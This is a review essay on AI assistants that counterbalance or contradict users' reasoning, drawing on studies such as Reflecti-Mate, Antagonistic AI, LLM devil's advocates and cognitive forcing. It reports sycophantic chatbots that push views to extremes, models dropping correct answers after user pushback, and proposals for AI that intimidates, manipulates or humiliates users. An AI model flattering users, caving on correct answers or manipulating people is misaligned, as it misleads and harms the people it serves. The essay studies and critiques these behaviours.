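Much of the language of balancing comes from Jung's *Psychological Types* (1921). He believed that the unconscious compensates for one-sidedness. An extravert, for example, may pay so much attention to the outside world that he neglects his own body. Jung describes a singer whose growing fame tempted him to overwork and who suddenly lost his high notes.

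This is a source of the idea, not evidence for it. Jung argued from cases like the singer's, but almost any illness can look like a correction in hindsight. Scientific American acknowledges that recent studies of personality and AI do not directly test his theory, because they generally measure extraversion as a Big Five trait. Jung also warned that reversing a person's type often harms them and can exhaust them. So even under his theory, an assistant should add to a person's usual way of thinking rather than try to replace it.

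### Four strengths of counterbalancing

Designs for counterbalancing differ mainly in how hard they push.

| Design | What the assistant might tell the man in Leeds | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| A question | "How did you find it the last time you moved?" | He may not have thought about this |
| An offered alternative | "You could also compare how often you would see your friends." | This may matter to him |
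| An argument from the opposite style | "A budget can't tell you whether you'll be happy. Go by how you felt when you visited." | He relies too much on figures |
| Open antagonism | "You're hiding behind a spreadsheet because you're scared to choose." | He relies too much on figures, and harshness will help |

An unnecessary question wastes a few seconds of the user's time. A misplaced argument may lead them to give up a sound method, and a misplaced insult may also hurt them. Designs that argue with or insult the user therefore need better evidence about that person than designs that only ask questions. But a question is easy to brush off, and someone who is certain of their view may need more than that.

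### How Reflecti-Mate chooses its questions

Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2026), in *Reflecti-Mate*, describe a chatbot that counterbalances through questions alone. The user first writes down their thoughts about a decision without help. A small language model, Phi-4, then splits the text into main thoughts and sorts them into categories:

- Internal thoughts concern feelings and personal values.
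- External thoughts concern facts, practical constraints and other people.
- Experiential thoughts concern past experience, the user's own or someone else's.
- Anything else goes into a category called "other".

The model also attaches elaborations to each thought, meaning reasons or details that support it without adding a new one. The chatbot then calculates four numbers:

- The depth of a thought is *D* = 1 + its number of elaborations.
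- The breadth of a category, *B*, is the number of thoughts in it.
- The fixation score of a category, *S*, is the sum of the depths of its thoughts.
- The average depth of a category is *S*/*B*, or 0 if the category is empty.

Suppose the man in Leeds elaborates twice on his pay, once on his rent and once on his moving costs. He also says he would like a change but does not explain why, and he mentions no past experience.

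| Category | Breadth *B* | Depth *D* of each thought | Fixation *S* | Average depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External | 3 | 3, 2, 2 | 7 | 2.3 |
| Internal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Experiential | 0 | None | 0 | 0 |

At each turn, the chatbot either explores, by asking for new thoughts, or deepens, by asking about an existing one. It explores with probability *ε*, so if *ε* were 0.4, it would explore in about four turns out of ten.

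To explore, the system picks the category with the lowest fixation score, here the experiential one, and asks a scripted question, such as what lessons from his past might help him decide. To deepen, it looks for the least developed thought in a category with low average depth. The experiential category has no thought to develop, so the system turns to the internal category, and the language model writes a follow-up question such as "You said you'd like a change. What would you like to be different?"

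The chatbot updates the scores after every answer. If he replies that he once moved to Manchester and left within a year because he knew nobody, the system might record one experiential thought with one elaboration. This raises the experiential score to 2 and leaves the internal category with the lowest score. The chatbot may not switch to that category immediately, because it tends to stay on one subject for consecutive turns. If he gives a short answer about a thought, the chatbot also becomes less likely to return to it.

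This method only requires the system to count what the man has written about this decision. That makes it more reliable in one way than guessing his personality or habitual style, which AI does poorly. But the count doesn't measure importance. If he writes "I can't leave Dad while he's ill" and nothing else about his father, that thought has a depth of 1, although it may settle the matter. "Fixation" is also a loaded name for a high score, since a person may write most about money because it is the main issue.

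### What happened when people used it

Tarvirdians and colleagues tested Reflecti-Mate on 128 people who were facing a major decision, such as whether to change jobs, have a child or move to another city. Each person wrote down their thoughts alone and then talked to a chatbot for at least ten turns. Half used Reflecti-Mate. The other half used a baseline chatbot that ran on the same language model and had instructions to broaden and deepen the user's thinking, but did not calculate any scores.

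| | Reflecti-Mate | Baseline chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that its questions helped them integrate "head, heart, and gut" | 72% | 44% |
| Agreed that its questions helped them elaborate on their thoughts | 72% | 79% |

The difference in the first row is statistically significant, but the one in the second is not. So Reflecti-Mate seems to have helped people feel they had considered more sides of the decision, but not that they had thought about it more deeply.

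The researchers also counted words with LIWC. They treated words about causes, insight and uncertainty as signs of analytical thinking, words for emotions as signs of emotional thinking, and past-tense verbs and words about seeing, hearing and feeling as signs of intuition. People who used the baseline chatbot wrote mainly in analytical language, however they had written before. With Reflecti-Mate, the three kinds of language were about equally common relative to the average. Its users scored half a standard deviation lower than the baseline group on analytical language and about a third of a standard deviation higher on emotional language.

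A chatbot that developers intend to be neutral can still influence how people think. The baseline had instructions to help users combine "head, heart, and gut", but its questions led people to analyse. A larger model than Phi-4 might have followed those instructions better.

The results are weaker evidence for Reflecti-Mate's method, partly because the chatbot's wording could affect the measures. The chatbot asks about past experiences, which people describe in the past tense, and the researchers count past-tense verbs as intuition. The man's sentence about Manchester would raise his intuition score even if he had analysed the move carefully. The chatbot also asks about "gut feelings" and what the user's "heart" wants, which may have made people more likely to agree that the questions had helped them integrate head, heart and gut.

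Tarvirdians and colleagues attribute the difference between the chatbots to Reflecti-Mate's running record of each user's thoughts. But Reflecti-Mate also had scripted questions, which the baseline lacked. A chatbot that asked every user about facts, feelings and experience in turn, without keeping a record, might have done as well. The experiments by Bond and colleagues on category names give some reason to expect this.

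The researchers wanted to broaden people's thinking while respecting their dominant style. They grouped participants by their language before the conversation, and report that those who started with mostly emotional or intuitive language kept that emphasis with Reflecti-Mate. But the emotional group's use of emotional language fell by the same large amount with both chatbots (d = −1.14), and the intuitive group's use of intuitive language fell slightly more with Reflecti-Mate (d = −1.86) than with the baseline (d = −1.60).

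Some of this fall was probably due to chance, because people selected for an unusually high score tend to score closer to average the next time. The clearer difference is that the baseline increased analytical language in every group and Reflecti-Mate did not. None of the groups was mainly analytical, so the study can't show how someone like the man in Leeds would respond.

Most importantly, the study did not measure decision quality. Participants did not have to decide anything, and the researchers point out that judging the results of such decisions would take a long-term study. Reflecti-Mate also does not give advice. It could ask the man how he had worked out when he would recover his moving costs, but would not tell him that he had forgotten the extra rent. Ten participants across the two groups complained that the chatbot only asked questions, or had expected advice.

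### Correcting a particular bias

Other researchers want AI to correct people's cognitive biases, which are systematic errors in judgement. This is a different aim, because a thinking style is not an error. A preference for figures may serve someone well, but confirmation bias leads people to look for and remember evidence that supports what they already believe, so their evidence is misleading.

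Gulati, Lozano and colleagues (2022), in *BIASeD*, propose systems that would detect users' biases and offset them. In their example, Sam believes a dietary supplement has remarkable benefits, reads articles that praise it and ignores those that mention risks. An AI could compare Sam's reading with the relevant material online, detect the imbalance and recommend evidence from other perspectives. They note that telling people about their biases is usually not enough, and suggest giving each person the remedy that works best for them. The paper is theoretical and includes no experiment.

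One-sided reading is not always biased. A person who reads only articles saying that the earth is round reads one side and still holds a true belief. To help Sam, the system has to assess the evidence about the supplement. If it merely recommended the opposite of whatever people read, it would correct some of them and mislead others.

Some systems make smaller corrections. Tarvirdians and colleagues describe one that asks investors for their reasons and returns an expanded version with facts they have overlooked. It is meant to counter anchoring, the tendency to rely too much on one reference point. The system only offers an alternative, since the investor can see what it added and ignore it.

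Pilli and Nallur suggest predicting when a person is likely to make a biased choice, so that a chatbot can intervene at that moment. Since demanding conversations made their participants easier to sway, the simplest intervention might be to ask easier questions before an important choice, which would help even if the chatbot didn't know how that person thinks. The GPT-4 family predicted people's choices more accurately than GPT-5 did, so a more advanced model that reasons well may still be poor at predicting people's mistakes.

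### Opposing a style or opposing a conclusion

An assistant can argue against how someone is deciding, what they have decided, or both. Suppose the man in Leeds has used figures and is leaning towards moving. The assistant could give him any of four arguments:

| | For moving | Against moving |
|---|---|---|
| In his own style | "You'd be £150 a month better off." | "Two trips a month to see friends in Leeds, at £80 each, would cost more than you gain." |
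| In the opposite style | "You've felt stuck for a year, and you loved Bristol when you visited." | "You were lonely the last time you moved." |

The arguments against moving counter the user's conclusion, while the arguments about feelings and experience counter his thinking style. An assistant can therefore challenge his style while supporting his conclusion, or challenge his conclusion using his style.

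The assistant needs a reason to think that moving would be a mistake before it opposes his conclusion. To oppose his style, it needs reason to think only that he has left something out, which can be true even if he has reached the right answer.

A question meant to balance a user's thinking can still be leading. "Weren't you lonely the last time you moved?" suggests a reason not to move, while "How did you find it the last time you moved?" leaves the answer open. Tarvirdians and colleagues try to prevent leading questions by instructing Reflecti-Mate's model to keep its follow-ups neutral and introduce no new viewpoints.

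An assistant could also ask only neutral questions and still be biased overall. If it asked analytical users about their feelings only when they favoured moving, it would discourage moves. Developers could test for this by giving the assistant two users who have written the same kinds of thoughts but lean in opposite directions, and checking whether it asks both equally searching questions.

### Antagonistic AI

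The strongest form of counterbalancing abandons politeness. Cai, Arawjo and Glassman (2024), in *Antagonistic AI*, argue that developers have been too quick to equate good AI with agreeable AI, and that systems which are rude, dismissive or confrontational could sometimes help people. They distinguish three types of antagonism:

- Adversarial antagonism treats the user as an opponent in a contest that only one side can win.
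- Argumentative antagonism opposes the user's beliefs, values or ideas.
- Personal antagonism attacks the user's behaviour, appearance or character.

Cai and colleagues' idea of contrarian output includes techniques much harsher than the arguing people usually imagine, such as intimidation, manipulation and humiliation. They suggest that these could build resilience, for example by letting someone rehearse a painful conversation before having it with their family.

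They developed these ideas by experimenting on themselves and holding a two-hour workshop in which 17 people worked in teams to invent antagonistic systems. One invention, Mirror AI, comes close to balancing a person's temperament, because it would challenge overconfident people and encourage those who are feeling low. Its designers considered telling them apart by analysing users' recent social media activity as well as their chats, but this analysis would be intrusive and could easily be wrong.

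Another, Holmes.ai, would intervene when someone was about to make a poor decision, such as ordering a takeaway they couldn't afford. When others asked how it would know what was good for the user, its designers suggested that it could always urge the opposite of what the user was doing and let the user decide. Holmes.ai would then not need to judge what was good for the user, but it would also object to good decisions, such as ordering a salad.

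Cai and colleagues encountered a similar problem in their tests, when a Llama 2 model told one of them that "quitting smoking is a stupid idea". A model told to be hostile can attack a good plan as easily as a bad one. Another of the researchers found that a relentlessly negative chatbot, Debbie Downer, improved their brainstorming, and still uses it regularly. A person testing a new idea may want every possible objection, since they can discard most of them, but such objections are less useful to someone trying to quit smoking.

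The paper sets three conditions for using antagonism responsibly:

- **Consent:** Users must choose it after a thorough briefing, control how far it goes and be able to stop at any time.
- **Context:** The system must suit the user's situation and state of mind, which may change from one day to the next.
- **Framing:** Users must understand why the system is behaving this way, for example because it is playing a part in a rehearsal.

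Consent to one kind of antagonism does not cover the others. If the man in Leeds asks a chatbot to attack his budget as hard as it can, he has not agreed to be called a coward. Cai and colleagues also recommend that designers try their systems on themselves first and consider offering users a debriefing afterwards.

These conditions would rule out an assistant that secretly infers a person's style and starts opposing it. They also limit who can benefit, because the people who most need contradiction may be the least likely to ask for it. Someone deep in a belief spiral might never switch such a mode on, and it might harm them if they did.

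Cai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether antagonism works. They did ask GPT-4 to criticise a draft of their paper as harshly as possible, and the resulting criticism was that they took ethics too lightly and had little evidence of benefits. They felt defensive at first, then revised the paper. The criticism was useful, but a polite reviewer could have made the same two points. Controlled experiments are needed to find out whether contradiction makes people more accurate.

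### When the system misreads the person

Counterbalancing can go wrong if the system misjudges a person's thinking style and so pushes them further towards the style they already have. It can also go wrong if the system correctly identifies what the person has left out but misunderstands why they left it out.

Counting thoughts instead of labelling people avoids some errors of the first kind, but a person may still leave something out on purpose. Tarvirdians, Hung and Oertel (2026), in *Why This and Not That?*, studied how often this happens. They modified Reflecti-Mate so that it paused whenever it would normally have steered the conversation towards a neglected category. It told the user what pattern it had noticed, asked whether they recognised it and why it might exist, and let them choose what to discuss next. The 62 participants, all facing major decisions, went through 232 of these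 pauses and gave nine kinds of explanation:

| Explanation for the pattern | Share of pauses |
|---|---|
| They had decided what deserved most attention | 27.6% |
| They identified a psychological tendency of their own, such as rationalising bad feelings | 19.8% |
| An emotion or need, such as guilt | 13.8% |
| The nature of the decision, such as needing to pay bills | 11.2% |
| Their habitual way of thinking | 8.6% |
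| They didn't know | 6.9% |
| The conversation itself, such as not having reached that subject yet | 6.5% |
| They disputed the pattern | 3.9% |
| They talked about the decision without explaining the pattern | 1.7% |

In more than a quarter of the pauses, people said the imbalance was deliberate. They attributed it to their usual way of thinking in only 8.6 per cent, or 28.4 per cent including psychological tendencies. A system that treats every imbalance as a thinking style to correct would often be wrong. In one set of 19 pauses where the chatbot had similar scores to work from, people gave eight of the nine kinds of explanation.

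These explanations may not be the real causes. People often invent plausible reasons for what they do, and "I decided to focus on this" is more flattering than "I didn't think of it". During the pause, participants also had to explain a pattern they might never have noticed. One researcher sorted the answers, and when language models repeated the task, their results matched hers only moderately, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

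In 45.3 per cent of the pauses, participants chose the direction the chatbot would have taken. If it had acted without asking, it would have gone against their preference more than half the time. When participants continued the conversation, 74.4 per cent of their choices moved away from the category they had discussed most, so they were not simply avoiding new subjects.

That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because someone choosing at random among three categories would move away from the main one 67 per cent of the time. People left to themselves would probably stay with their favourite subject more often than chance, but the study had no comparison group to test this. It also did not test whether asking led to better conversations or decisions. Participants faced nearly four pauses each on average, which could become annoying in an assistant used every day.

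Still, asking has an advantage that better inference would not provide. If the man in Leeds says he and his partner settled the question of her job last week, the assistant can return to the budget. If he says he hadn't thought about it, he has found the gap himself. If he says her job doesn't matter, the assistant has learned something it could not have learned by counting his thoughts, and it can decide whether to accept his answer or ask once more.

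## When does being contradicted by an AI improve reasoning?

Contradiction helps most when it gives people a good reason to doubt something they have got wrong. Disagreement for its own sake has produced weaker results. Few experiments with AI have measured whether contradiction makes people more accurate, and those that did found modest benefits.

### Considering the opposite

People can reduce their own bias by imagining that they are wrong. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, argued that several biases arise because people do not consider possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. Lord and colleagues tested this in two experiments with 150 people. One measured whether people judged new evidence on a social issue more favourably when it supported their view. The other measured whether people who had formed an impression of someone's personality looked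 mainly for evidence to confirm it.

Some participants were told to be as fair and unbiased as possible. Others were told to consider the opposite, for example by asking themselves whether they would have rated a study the same way if it had reached the opposite result. Considering the opposite reduced both biases more than being told to be fair did. Most people probably think they are already being fair, so telling them to be fair doesn't give them anything new to do.

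The method also reduces anchoring. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that a suggested figure influenced experts less if they first listed arguments against it.

An assistant could use this method without knowing whether the user is wrong or how they usually think. It could ask the man in Leeds, "What would have to be true for staying to be the better choice?" He would then have to supply the objections himself, so the method works only if he can think of some.

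### Sincere and role-played dissent

In a group, objections can come from a devil's advocate, someone assigned to argue against the option the group favours. *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reviews earlier studies in which devil's advocates led groups to re-examine their views more often and make better decisions.

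The psychologist Charlan Nemeth argues that sincere dissent works better than playing devil's advocate. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one of her experiments, in which each participant discussed a compensation case with three other people, whose arguments the researchers had written in advance. Two of them agreed with the participant that the payment should be low. Depending on the version of the experiment, the third also agreed, sincerely argued for a high payment, or argued for one because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate used identical arguments.

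Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. The researchers counted these and noted which were the participant's own and which repeated someone else's. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) reports that the devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more support for their original view.

Nemeth and colleagues then measured the number and quality of the solutions that people proposed. Sincere dissent did better than a devil's advocate, whether the advocate's real opinion was unknown, known to match the assigned position or known to oppose it. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth explains that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending. She adds that challenging a unanimous majority can free others to think for themselves even if the challenger is wrong.

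These experiments measured thoughts and solutions, not whether people reached a correct answer. They also do not show how people would treat an AI. A chatbot told to oppose every view resembles a devil's advocate, while one that disagrees because its own assessment differs is closer to a sincere dissenter. Researchers could test whether this difference matters by repeating Nemeth's experiment with an AI, giving all participants the same arguments but telling only some that the AI had instructions to disagree.

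### AI devil's advocates in groups

Chiang and colleagues hoped that an AI could play devil's advocate without putting anyone in the group in an awkward position. They recruited 350 people, who formed 120 groups of two or three and predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each person made a prediction alone and then saw one from RiskComp, a separate AI model. The group then discussed the case, everyone made a final prediction, and the majority decided the group's answer.

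In most groups, GPT-3.5 joined the discussion as a devil's advocate. It opposed either RiskComp's prediction or the view that most of the group had started with. One version asked three critical questions at the start and then said nothing. The other took part throughout, in three steps:

1. It checked whether each new message contained an analysis of the case.
2. If so, it checked whether the writer agreed with the prediction it had to oppose.
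3. If the writer agreed, it challenged their reasoning in one or two sentences.

Of the four devil's advocate designs, only the interactive one that opposed RiskComp made groups significantly more accurate than groups without a devil's advocate. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations, or at most about 7 percentage points (p = 0.047). This is weak evidence, because with four comparisons the chance of at least one result this good could be as high as 19 per cent (4 × 0.047) even if none of the designs worked.

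The improvement also came mainly from cases where groups had less need of a devil's advocate. The researchers had trained RiskComp on data that left out Black defendants with few previous offences, and it was right about only 37.5 per cent of such defendants in the experiment. Groups needed a devil's advocate most in these cases, but it did not reliably help them. It had access to RiskComp's predictions but no information about the gap in the training data, so it had no special reason to object to these predictions. RiskComp was right in about 56 per cent of all cases, so the devil's advocate opposed correct advice more often than incorrect advice.

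People in the most accurate groups felt the least successful. They also rated their teammates' contributions as less precise and less useful than the control group did. Chiang and colleagues suspect that constant argument made the discussion uncomfortable. Some participants stopped listening to the AI when it repeated itself.

Later studies have used AI to support junior members of a group who disagree with their seniors. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), one junior member said the AI had shown that "it wasn't just me who had a different opinion". Another thought it was better to save their energy if the group would make the same decision anyway. The researchers propose a hypothetical model in which moderate challenge improves both thinking and satisfaction, while too much overloads people and makes them stop using the system.

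*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) tested a system based on GPT-4o that summarised the majority opinion in a group, wrote a rebuttal and checked that it was not repeating itself. These rebuttals broadened the discussion and improved the atmosphere. In another version, the group's junior member could privately send arguments for the AI to paraphrase as its own. This often made people feel less safe and less satisfied, possibly because colleagues could guess who had supplied the argument.

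### Chatbots that disagree with one person

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje and colleagues found that agreeable chatbots made political views more extreme. They also tested chatbots that disagreed. According to PsyPost, in the first experiment they assigned 1,083 Americans to discuss gun control with an ordinary, an agreeable or a disagreeable version of GPT-4o, or to discuss cats and dogs. The disagreeable version had instructions to question people's beliefs and open them to other perspectives.

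Tech Policy Press reports that the disagreeable chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme compared with the control group. The agreeable one made them 2.68 points more extreme. Conlon and Schwardmann describe these experiments more cautiously, saying that such chatbots "sometimes" shifted attitudes.

The third experiment suggests that disagreement worked mainly because of the information that came with it. Some of the agreeable and disagreeable chatbots gave facts, while others only validated people or disagreed with them. Attitudes differed between the agreeable and disagreeable groups only when the chatbots gave facts.

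A less extreme view is not necessarily more accurate. Someone who is almost certain that vaccines are safe would be worse informed if a chatbot talked them into being unsure. Gun control has no agreed answer to check people's views against, so the experiment cannot show whether the chatbot improved anyone's judgement.

The number puzzle used by Batista and Griffiths has a correct answer. More people found the rule when they saw sequences that contradicted their guesses than when they used ordinary GPT-5.1, but random even numbers worked about twice as well as contradiction. Batista and Griffiths do not report a test of this difference. With roughly 100 people in each group, the gap of 15 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance alone, although more people dropped out of the random group than out of any other.

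A contradiction can be too narrow, because an assistant that only looks for the opposite of what the user said still lets the user decide what to examine. Suppose someone guesses that the numbers in a sequence go up by two, and the AI replies with 2, 8, 14. This refutes the guess, but the person can save most of it by deciding that the numbers go up in equal steps. A random sequence such as 16, 4, 30 also breaks the person's unstated assumptions, for example that the numbers must rise.

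This may be why broad information sometimes works better than direct opposition. Batista and Griffiths cite research by Leung and Urminsky, who found that people often search for terms like "caffeine health risks" instead of "caffeine health effects", and that broader searches helped them update their beliefs. If the man in Leeds asks for reasons to move to Bristol, an assistant could tell him how people who moved there generally got on, without having to argue for Leeds.

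### Questions and written provocations

An AI can also challenge people by asking questions. *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023) found that people judged the logic of statements more accurately when an AI framed its explanations as questions. The study had 210 participants, according to MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*.

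Suppose a newspaper reports that people who moved to Bristol earn more than people who stayed in Leeds, and concludes that moving raises pay. An AI could explain that better-paid people may be more likely to move. Or it could ask, "Could people who were going to earn more anyway be the ones who moved?" The question raises the same objection but leaves the reader to work out whether it succeeds. It is still a leading question, and it would mislead if the objection were wrong.

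*AI Should Challenge, Not Obey* (2024) proposes a more general role for AI as a "provocateur", which criticises people's work instead of completing it. Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *It makes you think*, tested a version of this with 24 people with spreadsheet experience. Each person used an AI tool to shortlist either charities for a grant or films for a family evening of bad movies. The tool suggested criteria, such as the amount of the grant. For half the participants, it also showed a provocation of up to two sentences beside each criterion, pointing out a limitation, risk or bias.

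Participants thought aloud as they worked, and some comments suggest that the provocations made them think. One person wondered what else they had missed. Another dismissed a criticism about box-office takings, but only after considering what a deeper look at the subject would involve. An irrelevant objection can therefore be useful if it makes someone explain why it is irrelevant.

However, provocations had no significant measured effect on how varied the shortlists were, how much people reported reflecting or how much they trusted the system overall. Twelve people in each group is too few to detect anything but a large effect, and neither task had a correct answer.

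Contrary to their purpose, provocations made people less likely to agree that they had considered whether the AI might be wrong (an average of 3.08 on a five-point scale, against 4.08 for people who didn't see them). People who saw provocations also felt more secure using the tool. They may have assumed that the system had already checked the answers. The researchers compared answers to at least 30 questions, so a few differences could be due to chance. But if this one were real, it would be a serious problem, because a warning beside every answer could make people less careful about whatever the warnings leave out.

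### Thinking before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing makes people stop and think when making a decision. In medicine, it can be a checklist, a pause before a diagnosis or a rule that the doctor must exclude an alternative. Unlike using a devil's advocate, it does not require anyone to disagree.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested whether prompting people to think about an AI's advice reduces overreliance, which means accepting the advice when it is wrong. The 199 participants saw pictures of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that had a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75 per cent of the meals and explained its suggestions.

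Some participants saw the AI's advice immediately. Others had to decide before seeing it, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it. Those who decided first could then change their answer. Another group had no AI.

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
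| Chose the AI's ingredient when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points, but when the AI's advice was wrong, people given a forcing design still did much worse than people without AI. Results did not differ significantly between the three forcing designs.

Overall accuracy hardly changed, because forcing people to think first also seems to have led some of them to reject good advice. Since the AI was right about three-quarters of the meals, the figures imply that when its advice was correct, people found the right ingredient about 72 per cent of the time if they saw the advice immediately, and 67 per cent with forcing.

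On these figures, forcing raises accuracy by 19 points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by 5 when the AI is right. It therefore improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about 21 per cent of the time (5 / (19 + 5)). With an AI that was right 90 per cent of the time, it would reduce accuracy by 2.6 points (0.1 × 19 − 0.9 × 5). The calculation is rough because the 5-point loss is inferred from averages and could be due to chance. But it shows why a delay that helps people use a poor AI may not help them use a better one.

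A system might avoid this drawback by adding friction only when it is likely to help. Chiang and colleagues mention adaptive designs, which change how people receive advice, among later attempts to reduce overreliance. Drosos and colleagues describe a stock-investment tool that might intervene only when the user is about to make an important decision. But it is difficult to detect when advice is likely to be wrong, and a system that could do so reliably could often correct the advice instead.

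*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a paper on writing with AI, notes that the most effective cognitive forcing designs often seem frustrating or cumbersome, and that too much disruption can make people perform worse. In the meal experiment, people found the system more complex with forcing. But their average trust was only slightly lower (3.72 out of 5, against 3.91), as was their wish to use it often (3.62 against 3.78), and neither difference was statistically significant.

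### Does friction help the people who need it most?

People high in need for cognition enjoy effortful thinking. If friction works by giving people a chance to think, it might help this group most and do little for people who prefer to avoid the effort. Buçinca and colleagues checked this by grouping participants by their answers to four questions about whether they enjoy thinking.

| Correct answers, advice shown immediately → cognitive forcing | Low need for cognition | High need for cognition |
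|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, when the AI was wrong | 9% → 26% | 8% → 29% |
| Right ingredient and best replacement, when the AI was wrong | 3% → 6% | 2% → 11% |
| Right ingredient and best replacement, all meals | 25% → 21% | 44% → 43% |

The researchers conclude that forcing helped people high in need for cognition more. In the second row, only the high group improved significantly, which supports this conclusion, but the difference between the two groups' gains (9 points against 3) may be due to chance. In the first row, both groups improved significantly and by similar amounts.

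People low in need for cognition were less accurate overall, but they were not more likely to copy the AI's mistakes in full. When they saw wrong advice immediately, 22 per cent chose both the ingredient and the replacement it suggested, compared with 39 per cent of people high in need for cognition. Many of their errors did not come from the AI, and a 30-second delay does not teach people which foods contain carbohydrates. They might have gained more from an AI that explained the subject or pointed out a specific mistake.

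Friction may therefore help least where people most need it, but this experiment is weak evidence for that. Developers should still compare groups in this way, because an intervention can look good on average while helping only the people who were already doing well.

### How contradiction goes wrong

A chatbot that contradicts people may not help them if they switch to one that doesn't. In experiments by Rathje and colleagues, people consistently preferred agreeable chatbots to disagreeable ones. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* also reports that participants saw the disagreeable chatbots as highly biased and the agreeable ones as unbiased, although both had instructions to take a side.

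People do not dislike every kind of disagreement. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices who worked on machine-learning problems with a more sycophantic and a less sycophantic chatbot rated the less sycophantic one higher for offering alternative ideas and helping them improve. People may welcome correction more readily when trying to fix a program than when defending a political view.

A correct objection can fail to improve a user's reasoning if the user trusts an AI less for disagreeing. One participant in *Invisible Saboteurs* had a mistaken theory about why a model was performing badly. The less sycophantic chatbot said the problem was overfitting, meaning the model had learned its training examples too closely to do well on new ones. The participant ignored the suggested fixes and later rated the chatbot as unreliable because it had disagreed with the theory.

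Contradiction can also harden people's views. Unwanted advice can provoke reactance, a tendency to resist when people feel pushed. Nemeth's participants responded to role-played dissent by thinking of more arguments for what they already believed, so a devil's advocate could leave someone better prepared to defend a mistake. The disagreeable political chatbots, by contrast, made people less certain on average, though some people may have become more certain.

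Another danger is false balance, where an AI makes a weak option look about as good as a strong one. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) instructs an AI to play devil's advocate when a group is choosing a job applicant. The AI must pick a rival to the group's favourite and give strong reasons for choosing that person, in no more than 75 words. The instructions sensibly forbid it to invent facts about the applicants, but they also forbid it to say which qualities matter more. If a group hiring a surgeon favours a qualified one, the AI can praise a rival with no medical training for being punctual, but it cannot add that punctuality matters far less than training.

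An AI may also abandon a correct objection when the user pushes back. Batista and Griffiths cite tests on mathematical and medical questions in which models changed a correct answer to an incorrect one in 14.7 per cent of cases after the user disagreed. The models, which are now old, were GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, according to Tech Policy Press. A model that objects and then gives in may do more harm than one that never objected, because the user can conclude that their view has survived a challenge.

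The most serious failure is for the AI to argue someone out of a correct answer. An AI that always disagrees gives no more evidence about whether an answer is right than one that always agrees, but a fluent argument can still persuade people. The experiments on forcing and devil's advocates counted correct answers, so their averages include any such losses but do not show how many people gave up a right answer.

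### When an objection is worth making

Whether contradiction helps overall depends on how many people are already wrong and how easily an objection changes the minds of people who are right. Suppose 1,000 people ask an AI about a decision, and 800 of them already have the right answer. An objection persuades 40 per cent of those who are wrong to correct themselves, and 10 per cent of those who are right to switch to a wrong answer. That is 80 people in each direction, so the number with the right answer stays at 800.

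| What the AI does | People corrected | People misled | Change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects to everyone | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Objects to 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones | 64 | 16 | +48 |

Objecting to everyone produces no net gain in correct answers here. People who are wrong are four times as likely to change their minds, but people who are right outnumber them four to one. The selective AI corrects fewer people but produces more correct answers overall. It needs some evidence that a person has made a mistake before it objects, but it doesn't need to be very accurate, since half of its objections (160 out of 320) still go to people who are right.

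The objection also has to address that mistake. If the man in Leeds says he will recover his moving costs in four and a half months, "You forgot the extra £250 in rent" gives him something to check. "Have you considered that you might be wrong?" doesn't identify an error, and "Money isn't everything" is true but doesn't correct the sum. The experiments by Rathje and colleagues also suggest this, since disagreement without facts made no detectable difference to people's attitudes.

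Finally, people must be able to reject the objection. In the example, most people who are right keep their answer because they can see that the objection is weak. Suppose the AI instead repeats itself until 60 per cent of the wrong people and 50 per cent of the right people give in. If it does this to everyone, it corrects 120 people and misleads 400. A persistent AI changes more minds, but loses the help of users who know something it doesn't. For example, the man's new employer may have agreed to pay the extra rent.

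People's accuracy improved with Conlon and Schwardmann's mostly agreeable chatbot, which suggests that people can use objections well when they are free to ignore them. The researchers found no evidence that extra thinking time explained the shift away from people's initial leanings. People probably benefited from the information, which an assistant can give without acting as an opponent.

None of the experiments described here compared opposition tailored to a person's cognitive style with opposition that was the same for everyone. The meal experiment gave everyone the same kinds of friction and divided the results by need for cognition. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro came closer in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance* by combining two kinds of dissent with two kinds of group. They sorted people into 25 groups, each with members who were all high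 or all low in cognitive complexity, which is roughly the number of distinct considerations a person uses to think about a problem.

Each group worked on a complicated planning task using either a devil's advocate, who criticises a plan, or dialectical inquiry, in which people debate two plans based on opposing assumptions. Groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer. Groups high in cognitive complexity made more recommendations. However, cognitive complexity differs from a preference for analysis or intuition, and the researchers did not match the kind of dissent to each group.

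A direct test would start with analytical and intuitive people who had all made the same mistake. Some would receive an objection in their own style, some in the opposite style, and the rest in a standard style. Every version would have to make the same point, so that only the style differed. The experiment should also include people who had made no mistake, because a style of objection that persuades everyone would mislead those who were already right.

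## How can an assistant adapt to a user without bending its judgement?

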